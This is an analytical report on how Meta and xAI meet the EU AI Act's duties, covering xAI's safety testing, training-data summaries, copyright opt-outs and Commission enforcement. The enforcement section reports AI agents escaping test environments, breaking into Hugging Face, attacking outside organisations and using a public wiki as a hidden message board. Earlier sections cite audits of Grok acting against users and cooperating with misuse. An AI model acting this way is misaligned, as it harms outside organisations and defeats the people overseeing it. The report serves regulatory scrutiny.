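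The **risk analysis** xAI publishes has narrowed while its framework has broadened. The Grok 4.20 card included a section on harmful manipulation, which used MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to get another to say a secret word without noticing. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games, and xAI inferred that its powers of persuasion posed no significant risk. xAI acknowledged that the test is very simple, and it provides little evidence of whether a model could change people's political views. After the June framework made manipulation one of xAI's four main risks, the cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 included no manipulation tests. They do cover sycophancy, and the Grok 4.5 card measures political and other bias in answers, but a model can be manipulative without being sycophantic or biased.

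xAI's published tests for loss of control have shrunk too. For Grok 4.20, it ran an automated audit that put the model under pressure in staged scenarios. The model acted against its user's interests in 14% of the relevant scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4. It cooperated with misuse in 32% of cases when its instructions encouraged this, twice the rate for Grok 4. Under the heading of behaviour, the two later cards report only honesty and sycophancy, plus the bias test for Grok 4.5.

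Yet the need for such tests is growing. xAI describes how an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make itself run faster. It worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven code changes, three of which xAI now uses in its chat service. xAI rightly presents this as an engineering success, but a tendency to sabotage or deceive matters more in a model that can rewrite the software it runs on.

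**Outside evaluation** at xAI is better than its framework suggests. xAI gave outside testers an early version of Grok 4.20 to look for gaps in its refusals and signs of deception or scheming. It gave others an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and reports that they confirmed its own findings on hacking. Providing an unrestricted version is one of the Code's harder requirements. But xAI does not name these testers or publish their results, and its framework contains no criteria for choosing evaluators. The Code also requires free access after release, which testing an early version does not provide.

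The framework covers **responsibility** only briefly, and its section on governance is two sentences long. It assigns "risk owners" to reduce risks and watch for incidents, which covers ownership and some of the monitoring. It does not identify who on the board or in senior management oversees them, or who provides independent assurance. In earlier versions, xAI promised that employees could report concerns anonymously and without retaliation, but the June text omits this. xAI may still have the policy, since California's law also protects whistleblowers.

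xAI used to say that it could stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. It now promises a documented security goal that also takes account of insiders and state-sponsored attackers. This is more ambitious, but it does not amount to a claim that xAI can stop them.

xAI's 2025 frameworks said it "may" notify law enforcement of an incident if it thought this was warranted. It now says it "will" report legally reportable incidents to the relevant authorities within the required deadlines. Not listing every deadline makes sense for a company subject to several countries' rules, but the AI Office would still want to see an internal procedure that includes the Code's deadlines.

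### What outsiders have made of the framework

The harshest public assessment of xAI's August 2025 framework is *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, published about two weeks later by AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices. It is one critic's close reading and gives no score. It argues that the framework would do very little to reduce risk. Its main objection is that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own.

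This criticism seems right about the criterion. A model could be honest on MASK and still pursue a goal its developers did not intend, or it could lie often for harmless reasons, such as playing a part. xAI argued that deception makes loss of control more likely. That is plausible, but it supports using MASK as one test among many, not as the only criterion.

AI Lab Watch also noted that xAI had not stated whether it met its own limit on restricted questions, and rejected the idea that a coding model could be exempt from the honesty criterion, because the framework made no exceptions. xAI acknowledges in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that people can use its coding model as a general-purpose chatbot, which supports AI Lab Watch's position.

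xAI had not replied to the criticism when AI Lab Watch republished it a week later. The June framework removes the MASK criterion, but xAI does not explain why, and has put no stronger criterion for loss of control in its place.

Other assessments cover xAI but examine this framework less closely. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2025, published before the August framework, found that all the major companies, including xAI, lacked robust safety strategies, according to Fortune. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes what the policies of twelve companies, including xAI and Meta, have in common and refers to the relevant parts of the EU Code, but does not rank the policies. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* scores what a company discloses against a list of indicators. xAI got zero, for instance, for how it tells users that it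 trains on their data. These scores measure openness, so a company could do well on them and still have a poor safety framework.

### What the signature added

xAI wrote its first draft five months before it signed, and had already promised a fuller version with thresholds. The August 2025 framework kept that promise, late. Nothing in it depends on the Code, and it lacks one of the Code's four risks. The December update responded to a law in California. So for eleven months after xAI announced that it would sign, its published frameworks show no clear sign of the Code.

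The Code's influence is obvious in xAI's June 2026 revision of its framework. Because of the Code, xAI now treats manipulation as a main risk and structures its framework as it does. The Code is probably also why xAI promises not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. These are substantive additions, but in the same revision xAI removed the numerical criteria that outsiders could have used to hold it to its commitments, although nothing in the Code required their removal.

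It is hard to know how much of this is due to the signature. The Commission gained the power to fine companies a month after the new framework took effect, and xAI would have had to meet Article 55 by then even without signing. Enforcement seems to explain the timing better, because xAI had already signed when it published the two 2025 frameworks that do not mention the Code.

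## Training data, copyright and technical documentation without the Code

Meta and xAI did not sign the Code's transparency chapter, and outsiders can't see how they meet the technical documentation duties it covers. Outsiders can see more about training data, because providers must publish a summary of it. But Meta's summary for Muse Spark and xAI's for Grok 4.5 leave the most useful fields almost empty. Neither company names any public dataset, and the only crawled site either identifies is X, the social network in xAI's corporate group. The summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which signed the whole Code, are not much better.

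### What the two chapters ask for

The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* includes a standard Model Documentation Form. The form gathers the details that two annexes to the Act require, one for the authorities and one for companies that build on the model.

The Code's model documentation form is public, so Meta and xAI could fill it in without signing anything. That would probably be the easiest alternative means of compliance, since the AI Office would struggle to call its own preferred form inadequate. Outsiders can't tell whether either company has done this. Their safety reports and model cards contain some of the same information, mainly about how they tested their models, but leave out other items on the form, such as the computing power used for training.

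The copyright chapter requires more changes in conduct. According to the European Commission, signatories agree to put their copyright policy in a single document, assign specific people responsibility for it, and train only on works their crawlers can lawfully access. The Code encourages them to publish a summary of the policy but doesn't require it.

Signatories' crawlers must respect robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs, according to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025). The rule on pirate sites covers sites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright "persistently and repeatedly" on a commercial scale. The Code envisages an official EU list of these sites.

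A company that has not signed the copyright chapter can choose its own methods of respecting opt-outs, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025) notes that the Act requires these methods to include "state-of-the-art technologies".

### The summary that every provider owes

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers all stages of training, from pre-training to final fine-tuning. The provider must publish the summary on its website by the time the model reaches the EU market, and wherever else it distributes the model.

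The Commission varied the level of detail to protect trade secrets. It asks for least about licensed data, because the rights holders already know about the deal. It asks for most about data that anyone could have downloaded:

- **Public datasets.** The provider must name and link to every "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, such as text or images. At most 33 datasets can pass that mark for each kind.
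- **Crawled websites.** The provider must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken from them. Small companies can list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

A company that crawled a million domains would have to name 100,000 of them in the second list, which is presumably why the Commission lets companies provide it as a downloadable file.

The rule is also unclear. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that providers did not know whether to rank domains separately for each kind of content or all together, or how to measure size. Video files are far bigger than text files, so a single ranking by file size could fill the list with video sites and leave out every newspaper. The Commission asks for a ranking that is "representative" across kinds of content, but gives no method.

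The explanatory notice describes the list as a summary in "narrative form". A company might also cite this wording to defend naming no sites, but the defence seems weak because the template gives "example.com" as a model answer. Trade secrets are a weak defence too, since the Commission had already weighed them when it decided to ask for the list.

Even a perfect summary would not tell a photographer whether a particular picture was in the training data. The Commission wants rights holders to learn where a company got its data, so that they know whom to ask. It recommends that providers voluntarily answer such questions about sites outside the top 10%.

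The duty to publish a summary of training data began in August 2025. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) found no summary from any leading developer, whether or not it had signed the Code. Many summaries appeared in the weeks before the Commission gained its power to issue fines.

### Meta's summary for Muse Spark

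The table sets the main fields of the template beside the answers that Meta gives.

| Field | What the template requires | Meta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the data | Tokens of text, number of images, hours of audio and video, in broad bands | More than 10 trillion tokens each of text, of images and video together, and of audio |
| Types of content | For example press articles, source code, films | One sentence about where the data came from, the same for all three |
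| Large public datasets | Name and link for each | No names |
| Licensed data | Whether the provider has licences, and for what kinds of content | Yes |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a description | No names, and the same sentence again |
| Crawlers | Names, purposes, behaviour, dates | A link to Meta's page about its crawlers; data "up to June 2026" |
| Crawled domains | The top 10% | The same link |
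| User data | Whether the provider used it, and from which services | Yes, from use of the model and from services "like Facebook and Instagram" |
| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that produced it | "A collection of generative AI models" |
| Other sources | For example offline material or human-labelled data | No |
| Signatory of the Code's copyright commitments | Yes or no | No |
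| Respect for opt-outs | A description of the measures | The same link, with a note that the page may change |
| Illegal content | A description of the measures | Cleaning, filtering, summarisation and ratings |

Meta's answer on user data is the clearest. In it, Meta discloses that it uses public Instagram posts for training.

Meta's answer on public datasets is much less useful. Meta says it used such datasets, but where it should list the large ones, it only describes its training data as a mix of public data, licensed data and information from its own products. If Meta used many small datasets, it's possible that none passed the 3% mark, but Meta could have said so. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, says most other developers at least mention Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but usually don't say which edition they used.

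The Commission lets a provider explain where to find the list of crawled domains, so using a link is acceptable in itself. But Meta describes the linked page as information about its web crawlers and doesn't promise a list of sites there. As of early August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found no provider that listed the specific sites it crawls.

In its answer on synthetic data, Meta refers to "a collection of generative AI models" without naming them, so a reader can't tell whether it used only its own. Competitors would like to know this, and the Commission wants the models named partly to reveal distillation.

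One answer also seems to conflict with the others. Meta reports no other sources of data, a category for which the template's examples include data labelled by paid workers. But Meta writes elsewhere in the summary that "external vendor networks" and its own staff "curated and enriched" the data. That sounds like labelling, though Meta may mean something narrower.

These look like stock answers. Meta's summary for Muse Image, a separate model, has nearly the same wording in every field, apart from the sizes and dates.

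Meta placed Muse Spark on the EU market on 8 April 2026 and dated the second version of its summary 8 July. The template's date format puts the day first, but Meta wrote both dates with the month first.

The first version of Meta's training data summary should have been public by 8 April. The AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) notes that it is missing, although the template asks for links to earlier versions. Meta may have published it on time and then replaced it. The second version covers data collected up to June, so it can't describe the model that Meta launched in April. It presumably describes Muse Spark 1.1, from July, but Meta lists the model only as "Muse Spark". Without the first version, there is no public record of what the original model was trained on.

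Signatories have similar problems. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is labelled "v1" and dated 29 July. But Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, from around 23 July, already compares OpenAI's answers for that model with xAI's, so an earlier version must have existed.

### xAI's two versions for Grok

The first summary for Grok 4.5 from SpacexAI (xAI's new name) is dated 8 July 2026, six days before the model's EU release. The company published a second version on 12 August, together with Grok 4.6. Both versions are still online, so readers can see what changed in the five weeks around the start of enforcement.

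The first version is a little more informative than Meta's. xAI gives sizes in the template's units, reporting more than a million hours each of audio and video. It has licences for text and images but none for audio or video. It also calls its crawler "xAI Web Crawler" and dates the crawling from January 2024 to June 2026. Naming the crawler is progress, because in December 2025 Stanford CRFM gave xAI no credit for disclosing a crawler's name or opt-out protocol. But it isn't clear whether that is the exact name a site's owner would need in robots.txt to block the crawler.

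The first version has the same main gaps as Meta's. Under large public datasets, xAI refers only to material "from publicly available sources from the Internet". For the crawled domains, it gives categories such as patent databases and community sites.

In the second version, SpacexAI adds several details:

- It names X as a source of posts, images, audio and video. The first version had only "social media".
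- It names Grok 4.3 as one of the models that generated synthetic data.
- It reports using data from the coding tool Cursor, with identities removed, in the extra training for Grok 4.6.
- It adds a statement on web opt-outs and one on pirate sites.

xAI writes in a footnote to the Grok 4.5 model card that the model had extra training on Cursor data. The July summary doesn't mention Cursor, and the August one links the data only to Grok 4.6. General phrases such as "data from users" might cover it, but a programmer would have had to find the footnote to learn whether Cursor sessions had trained Grok 4.5.

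The second version is also vaguer in one place. xAI previously wrote that the main domains "include" a mix of sources, but it now writes that they "may comprise" one, which is odd because xAI presumably knows what it has crawled.

xAI has a reason to disclose little. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes a lawsuit in which the company is trying to block a Californian law that requires high-level summaries of training data. xAI argues that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and violate its right to free speech. It would be harder to argue in an American court that a list of datasets is a secret after publishing that list in Europe.

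### Opt-outs and copyright policies

Both companies answer "No" to the question about the Code's copyright commitments. The question concerns only the commitments on opt-outs. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, although Maynard takes its answer to mean that it has not signed the Code at all.

A full signatory can answer "Yes", which lets readers look up its commitments, but it must still describe its measures. For a non-signatory, that description is the main public evidence of how it respects opt-outs, so one would expect Meta and xAI to write more than signatories do.

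Meta says only that it provides information about its crawlers on its developer site and may update it from time to time. Elsewhere in the summary, it says its crawlers are "designed to respect standard web protocols", which probably includes robots.txt. The linked page may well explain this properly, but Meta can change it at any time, so it is poor evidence of what the crawlers did while collecting data for Muse Spark.

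In July, xAI wrote that it "respects opt-out signals" and gave one example: it doesn't train on posts by X users who have opted out. That opt-out is a privacy setting on X, which belongs to the same group as xAI. It doesn't protect a newspaper's or photographer's work on the open web, where opt-outs under EU copyright law matter most.

The August version covers the open web. xAI now says that it respects instructions that crawled content "should not be used to train SpacexAI's generative foundation models". This is an improvement, but xAI names no protocol, and one could read the wording as covering only opt-outs that mention the company. EU law lets a site reserve its rights against all text and data mining without addressing each company separately. xAI should have made clear that it respects these general opt-outs too.

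In a new sentence on piracy, xAI says it uses a list of notorious piracy markets from the US Trade Representative "as a signal" when it decides which sites to exclude. It describes these as sites "recognized as persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright", which is very close to the Code's phrase. This shows what alternative adequate means could look like, since it pursues the same aim as the Code but uses an American list in place of European rulings. xAI would need to address two weaknesses in a gap analysis. The American list may omit a site that a court in Paris or Munich has condemned, and using the list as a "signal" is a weaker measure than committing to exclude the sites on it.

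Neither company describes how it handles opt-outs in datasets it gets from others, though the template includes a question about this and both use such datasets. If a third party ignored robots.txt when it gathered the data, the dataset may include opted-out content even if Meta's or xAI's own crawler follows robots.txt.

Neither company's summary links to a copyright policy. This is not a breach, because the Act requires providers to have a policy but not to publish it, and the Commission only encourages the link. Either company may have given the AI Office a full policy. But on the public evidence, xAI has explained slightly more than Meta about how it meets the copyright duty, and both have explained less than the template requires.

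### How the summaries score against others

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of these summaries. It gives each summary one score for transparency and another for usefulness. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness measures whether people can access the information and understand it well enough to act on it, for example to enforce their copyright.

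They break the template down into 242 questions. For each one, an evaluator gives 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, and a second person checks the result. As Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz explain in *Methodology* (2026), each question also has a weight from 1 to 25, and the score is:

score = 100 × (sum of weight × mark) ÷ (sum of weights)

The sums leave out questions that don't apply. The list of crawled domains counts most, with four questions weighted 25 each, while the two questions on the release date are weighted 1 each. A score of 95% earns an A+, 50% a C and 40% a D+.

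The paper itself covers only five early summaries. The grades below come from the website where the AI Accountability Lab has continued the work.

| Model | Developer | Signed the Code? | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | Yes | A | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | No | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Yes | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Yes | C+ | D+ |
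| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | Yes | C | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | Safety chapter only | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Yes | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | No | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | No | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Yes | D | F |

Meta's grades are the same as Anthropic's, and xAI's are the same as Mistral's. Meta's Muse Spark scored 53.61% for transparency and 48.64% for usefulness. The usefulness score is less than two points short of a C, so I wouldn't read much into the difference between Meta's D+ and xAI's C.

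The detailed scores for Muse Spark fit the walkthrough above. It scored highest on user data (86% for transparency and 100% for usefulness) and lowest on synthetic and other data (16% and 0%). For crawled data, it scored 56% for transparency but only 24% for usefulness.

Among the largest developers, signing the Code therefore doesn't seem to go with a better summary, which is not very surprising because the Code contains no commitment about the summary. The kind of data a developer uses matters more. Meta, OpenAI and xAI all report using all six main types of source that Maynard compares, from licensed data to their own crawlers. Apertus was trained only on public datasets, which are easy to name, and a developer that runs no crawler can skip most of the 46 questions on crawling. This gives small open projects an advantage, but it doesn't fully excuse the large companies, because SpeakLeash,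 a Polish project that does crawl the web, scored 84% for transparency on crawled data.

The grades warrant some caution. Mozilla, which campaigns for an open internet, funded the study, and one of its three authors leads the Mozilla Foundation's work on AI policy. The authors chose the weights themselves and acknowledge that neither providers nor the AI Office has validated the method. At one point, the Lab's page on Muse Spark refers to a summary for "MAI Image 2", a Microsoft model, apparently in text left over from another evaluation.

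A more serious worry is that Blankvoort and colleagues say they count the template's optional fields as mandatory, which would penalise a company for doing only what the law requires. But this doesn't seem to have hurt Meta on crawled data, which matters most. The published weights produce Muse Spark's score for that section only if the evaluators left out the optional comments.

The paper describes a low-quality summary as "potentially in breach" of the Act. The AI Office must decide whether it is, and is already questioning providers about their summaries. A grade of C is not a legal finding, but low marks that result from empty mandatory fields, as Meta's largely do, also suggest a breach.

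### The missing summaries

The AI Accountability Lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. They come from 13 developers, all full signatories of the Code. Google has 14 models on the list, Anthropic has six, and Meta and xAI have none.

The list of missing summaries can't show that non-signatories are more diligent. The Lab calls it preliminary, and the researchers' search method was more likely to find gaps at companies they already follow. They started with six well-known developers, chosen partly because they had signed the Code, and then used an index of open-source models to find more. Meta and xAI were among the six, so they aren't absent from the list simply because nobody looked. Other non-signatories received less attention. In August the Lab reported that it had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. It named Alibaba,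 Baidu and Huawei among those without one, yet none of the three appears on the list.

The Lab's coverage of xAI is also patchy. xAI released Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 after the duty began, and according to Maynard its first summary was for Grok 4.5. The Lab doesn't list the three earlier models at all, with or without a summary. This could be because xAI built them from the same training run as Grok 4, in which case the transition period until August 2027 would cover them. That can't explain why Grok 4.7 is missing, because it has a new base model. If xAI offers Grok 4.7 in the EU, it needs a summary.

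## Enforcement since August 2026

By early December 2026, four months after gaining its enforcement powers, the European Commission had sent formal questions to dozens of developers. It had announced no fine, no order to change or withdraw a model, and no formal investigation. The only publicly named recipients are OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the whole Code. It is not publicly known whether Meta or xAI received questions.

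### The Commission's powers, in order

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, goes through the four articles of the Act that matter here. In the order the Commission would normally use them, they allow it to:

1. **Request documents and information (Article 91).** This covers the records that a provider has to keep under the Act and anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance.
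2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If the documents don't settle the matter, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or have outside experts do so.
3. **Require measures (Article 93).** The Commission can tell a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
4. **Fine the provider (Article 101).**

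The Commission can skip some steps. It can fine a company for a misleading answer without evaluating the company's model. But under Article 93, it can require safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If the Commission thought Meta's safeguards against biological misuse were too weak, it would have to evaluate the model before ordering better ones.

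A recall would also have little effect on a model with published weights, such as Muse Glimmer, because people would keep the copies they already have.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that the AI Office called its first letters a "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one and may fine a company that ignores both.

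Outsiders can also prompt a case. Mätzler lists three new channels: a complaint tool, a tool for whistleblowers and one for companies that build on other developers' models. A European company that got too little information from Meta about Muse Spark could report the problem directly to the AI Office.

### The largest possible fine for Meta

The ceiling is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it applies to turnover in the financial year before the decision. Meta's revenue for 2025 was about $201 billion:

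0.03 × $201 billion ≈ $6.0 billion

If the Commission fined Meta in 2027, it would use the revenue for 2026.

The calculation assumes that the Commission would count the whole group's turnover. A ceiling based only on Meta's Irish subsidiary, the legal provider of Muse Spark, would be lower.

### Who does the work

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams shortly before enforcement began. The most relevant teams here are regulation and compliance, with 34 people, and AI safety, with 38. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

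The AI safety team evaluates models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the safety team has two fewer people than the official said.

These are small numbers for the job. The first round of requests went to more than 30 companies, which comes to roughly one company for each person in the compliance team, and that team has other work. The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

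The AI Office can get some outside help with testing. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support that work, and by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though neither model comes from Meta or xAI.

### The first requests, in August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Two days later, Euractiv published an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, who described two sets of questions.

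The first set covered safety and security and went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. The Commission asked how they protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The public documents from Meta and xAI contain little detail on several of these points, notably access for outside evaluators and, in Meta's case, physical infrastructure.

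The second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. This is the only known inquiry into the summaries. It seems to be mainly about missing summaries, so a company that published a nearly empty one may not have heard from the Commission yet.

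### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The later requests followed incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

On 7 September, the Commission confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report on another case, in which its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, according to Cornelißen. The date matters because Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the case for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

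By 9 October the Commission had asked both companies for information about the attacks, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described them as an investigation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, said the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

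In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a report by the news site Rapporteur that the Commission had asked both companies for "additional information". The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This request could be a second round of questions, or the report could be a fuller account of the October round.

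Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. The Commission says only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies.

Any such case would be legally difficult because the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the attacks as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. Article 55 gives this some support because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. The exemption would also be harder to rely on for a model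 already on the EU market when the incident happened.

If the Commission can act on accidents during internal testing, Meta and xAI too will have to describe in their gap analyses and model reports how they contain a model during such testing.

### Have Meta or xAI received a request?

None of the published reports names Meta or xAI as a recipient of the August requests, and Virkkunen declined to say who had received them. Meta didn't immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it, and neither did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Mistral. Euractiv doesn't list xAI among the companies it asked.

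Judging by the selection criteria, Meta, xAI or both may well have received the safety questions. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them in recent months, and the Commission has said it is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. Few other companies have models that count as "most advanced", and any reasonable list would include Meta and xAI. Either company could still have been left out if it had also been talking to the AI Office.

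Meta and xAI had both published training summaries by July, so the first reason for a request about copyright, a missing summary, doesn't apply to either company. They could have received a request for leaving informal questions unanswered, but outsiders can't know whether they did.

### Do non-signatories face closer scrutiny?

When Meta refused to sign, the Commission warned that companies outside the Code might face closer scrutiny, including more requests for information. The only two companies named so far as recipients of such requests are full signatories. This is weak evidence against the warning, because both companies had serious incidents that would have led any regulator to ask questions. Their cases do show that signing gives a company little protection once something has gone wrong.

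The August requests are slightly better evidence, but mixed. More than 30 companies received one, while the Code had 21 full signatories in September. At least ten recipients therefore had not signed the whole Code, and at least nine of those had signed none of it, since xAI is the only partial signatory. But many companies that develop general-purpose models have not signed, so any large batch of requests would probably include many of them. Some signatories probably received requests too, since every developer on the AI Accountability Lab's list of missing training summaries had signed the whole Code.

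The Commission also seems to have chosen recipients by how much contact it already had with them, according to an Agence Europe report that Cornelißen cites. This is close to the reasoning behind the original warning, which was that the AI Office would know less about companies outside the Code. But a company that answers informal questions promptly might avoid a formal request whether or not it has signed the Code.

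Public information neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. A proper test would compare the number and depth of requests sent to similar companies that have and have not signed the Code, which no one can do unless the Commission names the recipients.

### The Grok images case

The EU's best-known action over Grok began before the Commission had these powers, under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. Around the beginning of 2026, X users had Grok edit photographs of real people, mostly women and some children, to make them appear undressed or nearly so. On 26 January, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, including the spread of illegal images.

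The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against model providers, so the DSA was the obvious choice. It already applied to X as a very large platform and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The case provides little evidence of how well xAI meets its duties under the AI Act. The DSA investigation concerns what a platform did with a model, while Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act cover how the provider documents, tests and secures the model. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface makes the same distinction in an analysis of ChatGPT, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Böswald points out that the DSA doesn't regulate how companies build or train models and doesn't directly bind AI developers. A provider's AI Act documents can inform a platform's risk assessment but can't replace it.

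Sexualised images are also not among the four risks that the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to cover, so xAI could have followed the chapter closely and still had this scandal. Producing such images on a large scale is arguably a systemic risk under Article 55, because the Act's definition includes harm to fundamental rights. The Commission has not publicly made that argument against xAI.

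If it happened again, the AI Act would apply more directly. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that the July 2026 amendments ban AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December. It is separate from the duties on general-purpose models, so it applies whether or not a company has signed the Code.

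### Is enforcement too slow?

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the European Parliament. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Axel Voss, a German member from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-moving technology.

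Politics may be part of the explanation. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences, as Soares reported. A first fine under the AI Act would probably provoke a similar reaction if it fell on Meta or xAI, which are also American.

The Commission rejects the charge that it is doing too little. On 11 September, Regnier told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced". He said the Commission could evaluate models, require safeguards and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall models. Virkkunen has repeatedly said that the Commission is ready to take all necessary steps to make companies comply.

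Four months is not long by the Commission's standards. Its first DSA case against X opened in December 2023 and led to a fine two years later, in December 2025. If the Commission opens formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, it will have moved faster than that record suggests. But AI models change much more in two years than social networks do, and a model could be obsolete by the time the Commission reaches a decision on it. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight, told Soares that the first three to six months, which end at the start of February 2027 at the latest, were likely to "set the tone for years".

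A second criticism, harder for the Commission to answer, is that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, made this point in an open letter to EU leaders. They want the EU to be able to check companies' claims, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that companies also make many of the judgements behind these claims, such as what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as choices.

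This criticism applies to both companies. The Commission depends on Meta's own figure for computing power to know whether Muse Spark exceeds the threshold, and each company's public framework leaves some key risk limits undefined.

Article 92 allows the Commission to test a model itself rather than rely on the company's account, but no evaluation under that article is public so far. Until the Commission carries one out, its assessment of Meta and xAI will depend largely on what the two companies choose to tell it and on how well a few dozen officials can spot what is missing.

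## Whether the Code influences developers that did not sign it

Meta refused to sign the Code, but at least one clause in its safety framework almost certainly comes from it. Most of what Meta seems to have borrowed is procedural, however. Scores comparing companies also suggest that whether a developer signed the Code is a poor predictor of the quality of its safety documents.

The Code could influence a non-signatory in three ways. The AI Office can judge the company's alternative measures against the Code. The company can decide to sign because of the benefits. Or it can copy parts of the Code without signing, either directly or from competitors that follow it.

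### The Code as a yardstick

The Commission suggests that non-signatories carry out a gap analysis against the Code. If the AI Office judges Meta this way, any change to the Code matters to Meta, which has little say in it. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years and to share any updates with the signatories for their consideration. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories on applying the Code consistently.

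The standard for assessing companies is also becoming more detailed. The European Commission's October 2026 study on the eighth commitment, which covers who manages risk inside a company, includes a checklist. One way to meet the commitment is to put an executive who isn't also responsible for research or products in charge of monitoring systemic risk. Meta's director of alignment and risk works under the chief AI officer, who also promotes the company's models. Article 55 doesn't mention any of this, so an official using the checklist could ask Meta a question that the Act alone would not have prompted.

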